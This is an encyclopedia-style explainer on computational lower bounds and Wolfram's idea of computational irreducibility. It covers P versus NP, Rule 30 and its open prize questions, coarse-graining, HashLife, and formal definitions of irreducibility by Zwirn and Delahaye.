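# Computational reducibility and the minimum compute that hard problems require

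## What it means for a problem to have a minimum cost

Computational complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how much work a computer must do to solve a problem, usually measured in elementary steps and sometimes in memory. Many problems have a shortcut, a method that reaches the answer in far fewer steps than the obvious procedure. For others nobody has found one, and in a smaller number of cases mathematicians have proved that none exists. Such a proof establishes a *lower bound*, or *floor*, which is a minimum number of steps that every possible method must take. Cryptography depends on some problems staying hard to solve. Floors also matter for artificial intelligence, because they would set a minimum on the computation any machine would need to reason, predict or find a proof.

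Adding up the whole numbers from 1 to n is a simple example of a problem with a shortcut. Adding them one at a time takes n − 1 additions, or 999,999 when n is a million. The formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the same total with one addition, one multiplication and one division, whatever n is.

Those three operations take longer as n gets longer, since bigger numbers take more work to multiply. Suppose n has d digits, and count single-digit steps. Long multiplication takes roughly d² of them, while adding the numbers one by one can take close to 10^d additions. Changing any digit of n changes the total, so a method that skips a digit will get some cases wrong. Every method therefore needs at least about d steps. The physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram, in *Lower bounds [on computational complexity]*, applies the same argument to multiplication, where the fastest known methods come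 very close to that minimum.

### Counting steps

An *algorithm* is a step-by-step recipe that gives the right answer on every input the problem allows. Each input is called an *instance*, and the problem is the whole family of instances, usually an infinite one. For example, "Is 91 prime?" is an instance of the problem "Given a whole number, is it prime?"

The compute a problem requires depends on the size of its input, meaning the input's length as written down. This definition matters for numbers because a short numeral can represent an enormous quantity. Euclid's method for deciding whether two numbers share a factor calculates at most five remainders per decimal digit, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, so 500 are enough for a pair of 100-digit numbers. Looking for a factor of one of those numbers by trying every candidate up to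 its square root could take 10^50 divisions.

Instances of the same size can also take different numbers of steps to solve. The *worst case* is the largest number of steps an algorithm takes on any instance of size n. The *average case* is the mean over instances drawn from some stated distribution. Finding a name in an unsorted list of n names takes n comparisons at worst, and about n/2 on average if the name is equally likely to be anywhere. Floors normally concern the worst case, so they guarantee only that some inputs take many steps. Most inputs could still take few. A cipher with a few unbreakable keys and many weak ones is useless, so a worst-case floor is seldom enough for cryptography, as Lutz, Mhetre and Srinivasan point out in *Hard Instances of Hard Problems*.

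Researchers mostly compare rates of growth because exact step counts are tedious to work with. A cost g(n) is O(f(n)), pronounced "big-O of f", if, for some constant c, g(n) stays below c·f(n) for all large enough n. So 3n² + 50n is O(n²), but n³/1000 is not, because it eventually exceeds c·n² however large c is. The counterpart for lower bounds is big-Omega. A cost g(n) is Ω(f(n)) if, for some constant c greater than zero, g(n) stays above c·f(n) for all large enough n.

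### Why a floor is harder to establish than an upper bound

An *upper bound* is the cost of the best known method, and describing a method and counting its steps is enough to establish one. For example, the travelling salesperson problem is to decide, given n cities and the distances between them, whether some round trip through all of them is within a maximum length. Checking every ordering means going through up to n! tours. In 1962 Richard Bellman gave a method that takes about 2ⁿ·n² steps. For 20 cities, this replaces some 2.4 × 10¹⁸ tours with about 420 million steps. Bellman's method did not establish whether a faster one was possible.

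A lower bound on the number of steps a problem requires applies to every algorithm anyone could write, including those that rest on undiscovered mathematics. There are infinitely many programs, so nobody can test them one by one, and a proof has to rely on a constraint that they all share, such as having to read the input or write the output. Wolfram observed in 2002 that most of the general lower bounds then known came from simple arguments of this sort. These arguments tend to give low bounds, since reading n symbols takes only n steps.

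A long failure to find a faster algorithm does not prove that none exists. The 3SUM problem asks whether a list of n integers contains three that add up to zero. A known algorithm takes O(n²) steps, and specialists widely believed that no algorithm could bring the exponent below 2. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Bill Gasarch published a two-year-old draft listing the reasons for that belief. One was that many people had tried to find a faster algorithm, though Gasarch conceded in the draft that this was not mathematical evidence. By the time the draft appeared, the AI company Anthropic had an algorithm that takes O(n^1.9992) steps.

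### A floor belongs to a machine

The meaning of "step" depends on the machine. A *Turing machine*, which Alan Turing defined in 1936, has a head that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, moving one square at a time. A *random-access machine* is closer to a real computer and can fetch any memory cell in one step. A *Boolean circuit* is a fixed network of AND, OR and NOT gates, with a separate circuit for each input length, and its cost is the number of gates. An *arithmetic circuit* has gates that add or multiply entire numbers instead of bits.

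The minimum amount of computation a task requires can differ greatly between machines. For example, a program that reads along a string of n bits and flips a switch at every 1 needs about n steps to determine whether the number of 1s is odd. Writing the same function as a single OR of ANDs provably requires exponentially many terms in n. Wolfram cites this as a case where restricting the machine makes it possible to prove a minimum. We can infer little from that minimum about machines without the restriction.

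For general-purpose machines the gaps are smaller. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a Turing machine can imitate a random-access machine with at most a cubic slowdown. The *Invariance Thesis* is the more general claim that reasonable machines can simulate one another with at most a polynomial slowdown. Precise lower bounds can therefore weaken when they are translated from one machine to another. If a problem needs n⁶ steps on a Turing machine, that guarantees only that it needs about n² on a random-access machine. But a lower bound that exceeds every polynomial still does so after the translation, which is one reason complexity theorists care so much about the boundary between polynomial and superpolynomial time.

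Quantum computers are the likely exception to the rule that all realistic computers are polynomially equivalent. *P ?= NP* (Aaronson, 2017) reports that most computer scientists and physicists expect quantum machines to break this rule. Shor's algorithm factors whole numbers in polynomial time on a quantum machine, and no published algorithm does so on an ordinary computer. A parallel machine with enough processors can add a million numbers in 20 rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. This still takes 999,999 additions, but it reduces the *serial depth*, the number of steps that have to follow one another.

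People who build AI systems measure computation in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. One FLOP is typically an addition or multiplication of two numbers stored at fixed precision. Multiplying two lists of n numbers entry by entry and summing the products, which is most of what a neural network does, takes n multiplications and n − 1 additions, or 2n − 1 FLOPs. The closest theoretical measure is the size of an arithmetic circuit, but the two match only loosely. Real chips round their results and spend much of their time moving data, which a FLOP count leaves out.

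A bigger obstacle to turning theory into a hardware budget is that asymptotic lower bounds leave out constant factors. A lower bound of Ω(n²) is consistent with a problem that needs n²/1000 operations and with one that needs 1000n². At n = 1,000,000, the first needs a billion operations and the second a million billion. Until someone works out the constant, the bound can't give a number of FLOPs for any particular job. Aaronson defends the convention on the grounds that raw step counts vary too widely between machines to measure hardness, whereas the growth rate stays the same as technology changes. That seems right as a reason for the theory to work this way, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know the minimum compute a given computation needs.

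### Why a single question has no floor

Some one-line program correctly answers whether White can force a win from the opening position in chess. It is either the program that prints "yes" or the program that prints "no". Nobody has to know which, because the minimum compute for a problem depends on which programs exist, and one of these two is correct.

A program can solve any finite set of instances by looking up the answers in a stored table, as *Instance Complexity* (Ko, Orponen and colleagues, 1991) explains. This doesn't work for chess generalized to n-by-n boards, because no finite table covers infinitely many positions. Minimum compute requirements are therefore normally stated for problem families.

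There are ways to define the difficulty of a single instance, but each adds a requirement. Ko and colleagues define the instance complexity of an input x as the size of the smallest program that decides x within a time limit and makes no mistakes on other inputs, though it may answer "don't know" on them. A program that stores x and its answer always qualifies, so instance complexity is never much larger than the space needed to store x. An input counts as intrinsically hard when no qualifying program is substantially smaller than that.

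Wolfram's *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation* limits the size of the program and then tries every program within that limit. There are 2,985,984 possible Turing machines with two symbols and three internal states, and about 4.3 billion with four states. The fastest of these that computes a given function sets an absolute lower bound on running time for machines of that size, though a larger machine might be faster.

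One can also require a proof along with the answer. Printing "yes" is then not enough, and any method needs at least as many steps as the shortest proof has symbols. This sets a minimum for a single question, but it only covers writing the proof down, and finding one may take far more steps.

### P, NP and 3-SAT

As a first approximation, complexity theorists call a problem feasible if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n⁵. The class of yes-or-no problems with this property is **P**, for polynomial time. The class **NP** contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a machine can check in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP, because the checking machine can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself.

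The standard example of an NP problem is *3-SAT*. An instance is a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false. The formula joins clauses with AND, and each clause joins up to three variables, or their negations, with OR. The question is whether some choice of values makes the whole formula true. Aaronson gives this one, where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not":

(x ∨ y ∨ z) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y ∨ ¬z) ∧ (x ∨ ¬y) ∧ (¬x ∨ y) ∧ (y ∨ ¬z) ∧ (¬y ∨ z)

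The first clause requires at least one variable to be true, and the second requires at least one to be false. The remaining four force x = y and y = z, so no choice of values works. Without the second clause, setting all three variables to true is a solution. Anyone can check that certificate by reading through the formula once. Finding a solution, or ruling one out, looks harder. Three variables allow only 8 combinations, but a hundred allow about 10³⁰. Much faster methods exist than trying them all, and the best known method improved sharply in October 2026, but it still does not run in polynomial time, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

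In the early 1970s, Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently proved that a machine can translate any instance of any NP problem, in polynomial time, into a 3-SAT formula with the same answer. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would therefore yield one for every problem in NP. A problem in NP with this property is *NP-complete*. Hundreds of practical problems are NP-complete, including the travelling salesperson problem. So are some less practical ones, such as deciding whether a player of the board game Settlers of Catan can win on the current turn, an example Gasarch gives in Computational Complexity's *Demaine-Gasarch-Hajiaghayi have written a book that is a sequel* (2026). Whether P equals NP was still unproved in late November 2026, when *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) described a public attempt by AI agents to settle the question.

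Polynomial time is a crude measure of what people can compute. An algorithm that takes n^1000 steps counts as feasible and one that takes 1.0000001^n does not, though the second is faster at any realistic input size. Aaronson replies that such cases are rare in practice, and that polynomials are convenient because combining a fixed number of efficient procedures gives an efficient procedure.

### Undecidable, intractable, irreducible, expensive

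People often run four different claims together when they call something impossible to compute.

A problem is *undecidable* if no algorithm answers every instance correctly, however much compute it uses. The classic example is Turing's halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Undecidability is also a property of families of instances, since the answer for any single program and input is either "yes" or "no", and a one-line program can print it.

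An *intractable* problem has an algorithm, but every algorithm for it takes more than polynomial time. Showing that a problem is intractable therefore requires proving a superpolynomial lower bound on the time needed to solve it. No one has yet proved such a bound for 3-SAT, so calling it intractable assumes that P and NP differ.

Wolfram calls a process *irreducible* if nobody can find its outcome much faster than by running it. Irreducibility is relative to the compute the process itself takes, so an irreducible process can still need little compute. For example, a laptop can simulate a million simple steps in moments, even if no shortcut would give the result much sooner.

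The remaining claim is that a problem takes a lot of compute with today's methods, which depends on what people have discovered so far. For a long time, no known test for whether a number is prime provably ran in polynomial time on every input. Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena published one that does in 2004. Factoring still has no published polynomial-time method for ordinary computers, and nobody has proved that none exists.

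## Wolfram's claim that some processes have no shortcut

Wolfram first argued for irreducibility as a claim about physics. In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, Wolfram (1985) pointed out that much of theoretical physics consists of methods for finding a system's outcome without tracing every step. A formula gives the position of an idealised planet a million years from now with no more effort than its position tomorrow. Wolfram suggested that such systems may be the exception, and that the quickest way to find out what most others will do would be to simulate them step by step or watch them.

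In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram claimed that predicting an irreducible process takes almost as many steps as the process itself. This obstacle differs from chaos, where forecasts go wrong because nobody knows the system's starting state precisely enough. An irreducible process would take just as long to predict even for someone who knew its rule and starting state exactly.

### Cellular automata

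Most of Wolfram's evidence comes from *cellular automata*, which are rows or grids of cells that all update their colours at once by the same rule. In the *elementary* ones, the cells form a line, each cell is black or white, and its next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colour combinations, and a rule gives an outcome for each, so there are 2⁸, or 256, elementary rules. With black as 1 and white as 0, the eight outcomes, in order from 111 down to 000, form a binary number that Wolfram uses to name the rule, so the rule with outcomes 00011110 is Rule 30.

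Most of the 256 rules die out, repeat themselves or produce nested triangles when started from a single black cell, but Rule 30 doesn't. The left side of its pattern settles into stripes, while the column below the starting cell looks like a series of coin tosses. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, reports trying many kinds of statistical tests on that column and finding no significant deviation from randomness. Wolfram's company used Rule 30 for many years to generate random numbers in its software.

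### One cell of Rule 90 and one cell of Rule 30

Under Rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black, and otherwise turns white. If black is 1 and white is 0, each new cell is the remainder when the sum of the two cells diagonally above it is divided by 2. Pascal's triangle grows by the same addition, so the Rule 90 pattern from a single black cell is Pascal's triangle with the odd entries coloured black. After t steps, the cell x places to the right of the centre is black exactly when the binomial coefficient C(t, k) is odd, where k = (t + x)/2. If t + x is odd, the cell is white.

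For the cell 40 places right of the centre at step 1,000, k is 520. C(1000, 520) has 300 digits, but the binary digits of 1,000 and 520 are enough to tell whether it is odd. By a nineteenth-century theorem of Édouard Lucas, C(t, k) is odd exactly when t has a 1 in every binary place where k has a 1. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (Nersissian, 2026) uses this theorem to study Rule 30.

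```
1000 = 1111101000
 520 = 1000001000
```

Both 1s in the binary form of 520 line up with 1s in the binary form of 1000, so the cell is black. For the cell two places further right, k is 521, or 1000001001 in binary. Its last digit is 1 and the last binary digit of 1000 is 0, so that cell is white. Each answer takes at most ten comparisons.

Rule 30 looks hardly more complicated. If p, q and r are the values of the left neighbour, the cell and the right neighbour, the cell's new value is 1 if p + q + r + qr is odd and 0 if it is even. Without the product qr, this would be Rule 150, which has formulas much like those of Rule 90. Wolfram remarks that in a sense all the complexity of Rule 30 comes from that one term.

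A cellular automaton can have a closed formula even if its rule multiplies cell values together. Under Rule 22, a cell turns black if exactly one of the three cells above it is black, and writing that as arithmetic requires multiplying all three values. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) proves a closed formula for the pattern that Rule 22 produces from one black cell. The formula implies, for example, that row 1,000 contains exactly 64 black cells. Nobody knows whether Rule 30 has a similar formula.

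That leaves direct simulation. Colours can spread by only one cell per step, so the cells that matter for the centre cell at step t form a diamond of about t²/2 cells.

| Step t | Rule 90: binary digits to compare | Rule 30: cell updates to reach the centre cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 501,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | about 500 billion |
| 1,000,000,000 | 30 | about 5 × 10¹⁷ |

Computers do these updates quickly, because one machine instruction can update a whole machine word of cells. Wolfram's desktop computer found the first 100,000 centre cells in under 0.4 seconds. But ten times as many steps still takes a hundred times as much work, and as of 2019 Wolfram knew of no method whose work grows with an exponent below 2.

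### From universality to irreducibility

Besides pointing to the lack of a known formula for Rule 30, Wolfram makes a more general argument. In 1985 he argued that a computer is itself a physical system and can find the outcome of its own run only by carrying it out. The 2002 book extends this argument to *universal* automata, which can run any program encoded in their starting row. Since a universal system can emulate every other system, Wolfram argued, it can emulate any machine built to compute its outcome faster, and that machine would then have to run faster than itself.

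Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 is universal by assembling the small moving structures in its pattern into a system already known to be universal. Nobody has proved the same for Rule 30, whose pattern has no obvious parts to build with. Castronuovo, Dennunzio and Margara (2026), in *Computing Functions Through the Orbits of Dynamical Systems*, found a different kind of versatility in Rule 30. They put logical variables in some of the starting cells, so that every later cell holds a logical function of those variables. They then checked by computer that a single run can produce all of the more than four billion functions of five variables. They distinguish this from universality because nobody gives the automaton a program.

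Wolfram's argument about outrunning can be turned into a proof by constructing a program that does the opposite of what a predictor says it will do. Suppose a predictor takes any starting row of a universal automaton and any step number T, and determines in far fewer than T steps whether the program in that row will have answered "yes" by step T. The automaton can run any program, including one that computes the predictor's prediction for its own row and then answers the opposite. If this program finishes before step T, the predictor is wrong about that row. So no predictor can be both very fast and right about every starting row.

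How fast the predictor must be for this argument to apply depends on how much extra time emulation takes. If the automaton needs t² steps to emulate t steps of the predictor, the contrary program finishes in time only when the predictor takes fewer than about √T steps. In that case, the argument doesn't rule out a predictor that takes T^0.8 steps, although at T = 1,000,000 it would be about 16 times faster than the automaton.

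A bigger problem for Wolfram is that the argument produces only one difficult start for each predictor, and other starts can be easy. Rule 110 is universal, but if every cell starts white, they all stay white forever. Theorists have since defined irreducibility rigorously and connected it with *P-completeness*, a formal sign that a problem resists parallel speed-up, but those results also concern families of starts. Wolfram conceded the point in 2019. Universality guarantees that every computation has a suitable start, but it doesn't establish what happens from a particular start or how long it takes to find out.

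### The Principle of Computational Equivalence

Wolfram uses the *Principle of Computational Equivalence* to extend his claim from some starting conditions to ordinary ones. The Principle holds that almost every process whose behaviour is not obviously simple reaches the same, maximum level of computational sophistication. Wolfram applies this even to typical simple starting conditions, so predicting Rule 30 from one black cell faster than by running it would be as hard as doing the same for a universal computer. Without the Principle, the universality argument does not support a claim about that run.

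The Principle is a conjecture. In 2007 Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether a Turing machine with two states and three colours is universal, as he suspected. Alex Smith won it by proving that it is, and Wolfram Science's *The Wolfram 2,3 Turing Machine Research Prize* presents the result as new evidence for the Principle. The proof does support the idea that very simple rules are often universal. But it is again about what the machine can do from suitable starting conditions, and doesn't bear on whether simple ones lead to sophisticated computation.

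Some reviewers have complained that the Principle is too vague to assess. *Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence*, a critical review, notes that the book describes the Principle only in words and never states it formally. The reviewer concedes that the same is true of the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can carry out anything people would recognise as an algorithm. Wolfram anticipated the complaint. He argued that although the Principle may sound vague, it makes the definite and surprising claim that there is essentially only one level of sophistication above the obviously simple, where one might have expected a vast range.

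The comparison with the Church–Turing thesis seems generous to Wolfram. A single algorithm that no Turing machine could run would refute that thesis. Counterexamples would not necessarily refute the Principle, because it covers only "almost all" processes that are not "obviously simple". Wolfram has found one class of counterexamples, systems that look complex but still have shortcuts, and suspects that such systems are very rare.

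The 2019 prize announcement contains another awkward case. When successive powers of 3 are written in base 6, one to a row, the digits form a complicated pattern that a cellular automaton can also generate. The automaton has to go through 1,000 rows to reach 3^1000, but repeated squaring computes it in 14 multiplications. For large n, computing 3^n this way with fast multiplication takes only a little more than n steps, while the automaton needs roughly n² cell updates. Someone who saw only the pattern might well have called it irreducible. The shortcut works because the factors in a multiplication can be grouped in any way, and nobody has found a comparable fact about Rule 30.

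### The Rule 30 prizes

In October 2019 Wolfram offered $30,000 for the answers to three questions about the centre column of Rule 30 when the pattern starts from one black cell. The first is whether the column ever begins to repeat, which it hasn't in the first billion steps. The second is whether black and white cells occur equally often in the long run. The first billion cells include 500,025,038 black ones and 499,974,962 white ones. The third is whether finding the nth cell requires at least about n steps of computation.

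The third question concerns the minimum computation required, and the known bounds are far apart. Simulation gives an upper bound of about n², while the only lower bound Wolfram could offer was about log n, the time it takes to read the digits of n. He strongly suspects that the answer to the question is yes, but he also has no doubt that someone could reduce the computation somewhat below n², since most arrangements of black and white never occur in the pattern. He tried to train a neural network to predict the column, without success.

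Wolfram's formal version of the question is stricter than his verbal one. In words, the question is whether any method takes fewer than order n steps, but in the formula it is whether any machine can keep its steps below some fixed multiple of n. A method that took 5n steps would therefore give a negative answer to the formal question but leave the informal one open.

A "yes" to the third question would also settle the first. If the column eventually repeated every p steps, one could find the nth cell by dividing n by p and looking up the remainder in a table, which takes far fewer than n steps.

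All three questions were still open in October 2026, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, the web page of an amateur project on the problem. Most of the progress has been on repetition. Erica Jen proved in 1986 that no two columns can both become periodic. For neighbouring columns, the proof uses the fact that the colours of a cell and its right neighbour, together with the cell's next colour, determine the colour of its left neighbour. Two complete neighbouring columns therefore determine every column to their left. If both repeat every p steps from some step on, so does every column further left. A column far enough to the left is still white throughout the next p steps, so it would have to stay white forever, but the edge of the pattern eventually reaches it and turns a cell black.

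*Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, September 2026) proves that no column can settle permanently on one colour if the pattern starts from a finite set of black cells. Jen's work had already ruled out permanent black. Keeping a column white forever would require infinitely many black cells to its left. Under Rule 90, by contrast, a white centre cell stays white forever if the pattern starts with just one black cell on each side of it. The next case for Rule 30 is a column that ends up alternating between black and white, which nobody has ruled out. Even a complete answer to the first question would leave the third open, because many sequences never repeat but still have a quick formula.

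### Pockets of reducibility

Wolfram ends his 1985 paper by allowing that simpler computations may answer some questions about an irreducible process. He now calls such questions *pockets of computational reducibility*. In Rule 30, for example, every cell outside the triangle that spreads from the starting cell is white, and checking whether a cell lies outside it takes almost no computation.

Less obvious pockets lie along the right edge of the triangle. Nersissian gives a formula for the cell seven places in from that edge at step n. It is black exactly when this sum is odd:

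C(n + 10, 14) + C(n + 1, 9) + C(n, 16)

Each term takes one round of Lucas's digit comparison. At step 1,000 only the middle term is odd, so the cell is black. This calculation doesn't require simulating the thousand rows above it. Every diagonal parallel to the right edge repeats after a number of steps that is a power of 2, and has a formula of this kind.

This doesn't give a shortcut to the centre column, because the centre cell lies one diagonal deeper at each step. The 54th diagonal takes 4,194,304 rows to repeat, and Nersissian proved that the periods grow without limit. Nersissian also distinguished the time needed to use a formula from the time needed to find it. A formula for the millionth diagonal might be quick to use once found, but finding it could take as long as running Rule 30.

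Wolfram maintains that every irreducible process has infinitely many pockets of reducibility. He argues informally that a finite list of regularities covering everything would be a complete theory of the process, which irreducibility rules out, so there should always be another regularity to find. That last step doesn't follow, because a process could have a few regularities and only disorder beyond them. Rule 30 does have infinitely many regularities, in its diagonals. But even infinitely many pockets might not include one that contains a question people care about. Wolfram conjectures that general relativity, quantum mechanics and statistical mechanics are all large pockets in an irreducible universe, which would explain how physics is possible at all. The unsigned explainer *If the universe is irreducible, how is physics even possible?* on wolfram-physics.pages.dev rightly calls this a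 proposal. Wolfram's views on what AI can do for science start from the same idea.

### Looking at the pattern from further away

Physicists seldom need every detail of a system. They describe a gas by its pressure and temperature, without tracking each molecule. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether leaving out detail in this way, called *coarse-graining*, would make complex automata predictable.

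They divided the row into blocks of N cells and chose a table that replaced each possible block with a single coarse symbol. Then they ran the original rule for N steps on every possible group of three neighbouring blocks. The coarse-graining worked if the middle block's new symbol depended only on the three blocks' original symbols. In that case the symbols form their own cellular automaton, and each of its steps covers N steps of the original. If the test failed, they tried another table or another N.

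Rule 146, for example, produces random-looking patterns. We can group its cells into blocks of three and call a block black only if all three cells are black. The blocks then follow Rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black. Black regions shrink steadily from their ends, so we can predict how long a large black patch in Rule 146 will last, even with no shortcut for the fine detail around it.

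Israeli and Goldenfeld found a working coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 elementary rules, but many of these brought little or no gain in predictability. For Rule 110, using blocks of six cells let them replace 64 possible blocks with 63 symbols, which is barely a reduction. They also reduced Rule 110 to Rule 0, which turns every cell white in one step. This works because the sequence 01010 can appear in the starting row of Rule 110 but never arises later. If one marks only the blocks with that sequence, all the marks vanish after one coarse step. This was the only case they found in which an elementary rule already proven universal became a predictable elementary rule, and they call the resulting prediction trivial.

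The 16 failures were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror-image or colour-swapped versions. Israeli and Goldenfeld didn't know whether the cause was limited computing power or something deeper. Rule 154 behaves fairly simply, so a failure to coarse-grain a rule isn't good evidence that the rule is irreducible. Their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, argues that almost all automata can be coarse-grained at a large enough scale, because the rules that govern large scales must be simple. That presumably includes Rule 30, but a coarse description of it might contain nothing useful about the centre column.

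Wolfram can accept all of this. In the 2002 book, Wolfram already allowed for "superficial" reducibility in irreducible systems and recommended trying the traditional methods of science on any system, since nobody can know in advance how far they will get. Israeli and Goldenfeld object that the difference between superficial and real reducibility has no clear definition. They have a point, because if each new shortcut can count as superficial, no discovery about large-scale behaviour will ever refute the claim that a system is irreducible. By contrast, a method that found the nth centre cell in √n steps would refute Wolfram's answer to the third prize question.

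### Storing results instead of recomputing them

HashLife, an algorithm that Bill Gosper published in 1984, speeds up cellular automata without losing any detail. It computes what the middle of a block of cells will look like some steps later, stores the result, and reuses it when the same block appears again. It also combines stored blocks into larger ones, whose results reach further into the future. On orderly patterns in the Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton, HashLife can jump ahead by billions of steps. The Game of Life is universal, so universality doesn't prevent enormous savings on particular runs.

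The method depends on repetition, and Rule 30 seems to produce little. All blocks of a given length appear to occur about equally often in its rows, so Wolfram doubts that stored results would help much. They would help a bit. For example, a table could list all 2³⁰ blocks of 30 cells, about a billion, and give each block's middle ten cells after ten steps. Each lookup would then replace 100 cell updates. For the billionth centre cell, that cuts 5 × 10¹⁷ updates to about 5 × 10¹⁵ lookups. A longer run would justify a larger table, but the speedup grows only with the square of log n, so the exponent stays at 2.

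Wolfram considered this type of speed-up in 2002, noting that one can always write a rule that performs several steps of another rule at once, but that the new rule is more complicated. In the example, the new rule needs a table with a billion entries. Still, a speed-up by a factor of 100 would matter a great deal to someone paying for the computation, and "almost as many steps" doesn't specify how large a saving would make a process reducible.

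### Programs that compete, and programs with bugs

MathWorld's *Computational Irreducibility* summarises two 2026 essays in which Wolfram applied irreducibility to software. The June essay, *Games Between Programs*, is about contests between small programs that each follow a fixed strategy. Wolfram argues that even when both programs are fully known, playing the game may be the only way to find out which will win.

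In July, *Towards a Theory of Bugs* discussed software testing. A program can give the right output on every input its developers try and then fail on the next one. This can happen without irreducibility, since a program could store the right answers for the tested inputs and print nonsense for the rest. Wolfram also claims that no finite summary can capture everything an irreducible program will do, so a developer can't replace the missing tests with a complete description of its behaviour. Developers can still prove particular properties of such a program, and Wolfram regards each proof as using a pocket of reducibility.

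## Formal definitions of irreducibility, and steps that must be done in order

Wolfram's claim that nobody can learn the nth state of an irreducible process without running it is hard to test, because he doesn't specify what counts as running the process. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) turns the claim into a definition precise enough to prove theorems about. Other researchers have asked whether the steps of a process must be done one after another or could be divided among many processors.

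### Why the obvious definitions fail

Taken literally, Wolfram's wording makes a process irreducible only if every method of finding its nth state passes through the same n − 1 earlier states. Almost nothing would meet that condition. For example, a program could run Rule 30 with black and white swapped, then swap the colours back in the last row. It would skip nearly all of Rule 30's rows but do just as much work. Zwirn and Delahaye make the same point with a pair of programs, one that goes through slightly altered states and one that corrects the final state.

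They also tried measuring how complicated the rows are. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Requiring an automaton's nth row to always be more complex than the number n is not enough to make it irreducible, because the condition can be met by an automaton that adds a black cell to each end of a black line, whose nth row is easy to predict. The condition also fails for the centre column of Rule 30, because each step gives only a single 0 or 1, which is never complex.

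One could also define irreducibility by speed alone, calling an automaton irreducible if no program finds its nth row in fewer than order n² steps. Zwirn and Delahaye rejected this definition as incomplete, because a program might compute the row in an entirely different way and happen to be no faster. The speed definition is enough, though, for someone who only wants to know the minimum compute.

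### Machines that write out every value

Their final definition applies to any function f from whole numbers to whole numbers. For example, f(n) could encode the nth row of an automaton. An *enumerating machine* for f computes f(n) by writing down f(1), f(2) and so on, in order, until it reaches f(n). Every computable function has such a machine, since a program can always compute the values one at a time. The *efficient* enumerating machine is the fastest of these, ignoring constant factors. For Rule 30's rows, it takes about n² steps.

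An *approximation* of an enumerating machine produces intermediate results r₁, r₂, ..., rₙ, which needn't equal the values of f, but one fixed helper program must turn each rᵢ into f(i) quickly. If the efficient enumerating machine takes T(n) steps to reach f(n), it spends an average of T(n)/n steps per value. The 2011 definition requires the helper to take far fewer steps than that.

The colour-swapping program narrowly misses this requirement. Its rᵢ is row i with the colours swapped, so the helper only has to swap them back, but a row can have 2n + 1 cells, and swapping that many takes about as long as the average step. Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, pointed out that any helper has to write out f(i), and that when the rows keep growing, the writing alone takes about as long as the average step. The 2013 definition therefore allows the helper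 a constant multiple of the average, and calculates the average from the fastest machine of any kind. The colour-swapping program then qualifies, provided there is no faster way to compute Rule 30.

Under the 2011 definition, a function is *computationally irreducible* if every machine that computes it is an approximation of an enumerating machine. Any program that computes the function must therefore produce something close to each earlier value along the way.

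Zwirn later distinguished functions for which this holds at every n, called *strongly* irreducible, from those for which it holds at infinitely many n. To see why the distinction is needed, take a strongly irreducible f and define g so that g(1), g(3), g(5), ... are the values of f, while g(2), g(4), g(6), ... are all 1. The values of g at even n are trivial to find, but those at odd n are as hard to find as the values of f.

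### What their theorem proves

Zwirn and Delahaye proved that if f is irreducible, no machine computes f(n) faster than the efficient enumerating machine, apart from constant factors. By definition, any machine M that computes f produces the intermediate results r₁ to rₙ. A second machine can copy M but pause whenever an rᵢ appears, run the helper, write down f(i) and continue. This second machine is an enumerating machine, so it can't be faster than the efficient one. The n pauses together take at most a constant multiple of M's running time, so M can be faster than the efficient machine by at most a constant factor.

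The theorem shows that a process can't be sped up if there is no other route to its result, as Wolfram's intuition suggests. But it doesn't establish that any particular process is irreducible. Its premise is a claim about every possible program, and lower bounds are hard to prove because they require claims of this kind.

Proving that the centre column of Rule 30 is strongly irreducible is at least as hard as answering Wolfram's third prize question, which was still open in October 2026. Let f(n) be the nth cell of the column. An enumerating machine has to write down n cells, which takes at least n steps. If the column were strongly irreducible, the theorem would imply that finding the nth cell alone also takes at least n steps, up to a constant factor, and that would answer Wolfram's question as he put it in words.

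The reverse implication is false. Every method of finding the nth cell might take n² steps, even if some methods never compute the earlier cells. The problem would then have a high minimum compute requirement without being irreducible in this sense. Zwirn also assumes that each function under study has a fastest program, up to constant factors, which is false for some artificial problems.

### Candidates that have shortcuts

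Zwirn and Delahaye ended with a list of possible irreducible functions. It included 2ⁿ in decimal, n!, the nth prime number, Rule 30 and Rule 110. The first three have shortcuts:

- Writing out every power of 2 up to 2ⁿ takes about 0.15n² digits. Repeated squaring with fast multiplication reaches 2ⁿ in only slightly more than n steps.
- To find n!, a program can multiply the numbers from 1 to n in pairs, then multiply the products in pairs, and so on. This skips almost all the smaller factorials and takes far fewer than n² steps.
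- Mathematicians can count the primes below x in about x^(2/3) steps without listing them, so they can find the nth prime much faster than by going through all the earlier ones.

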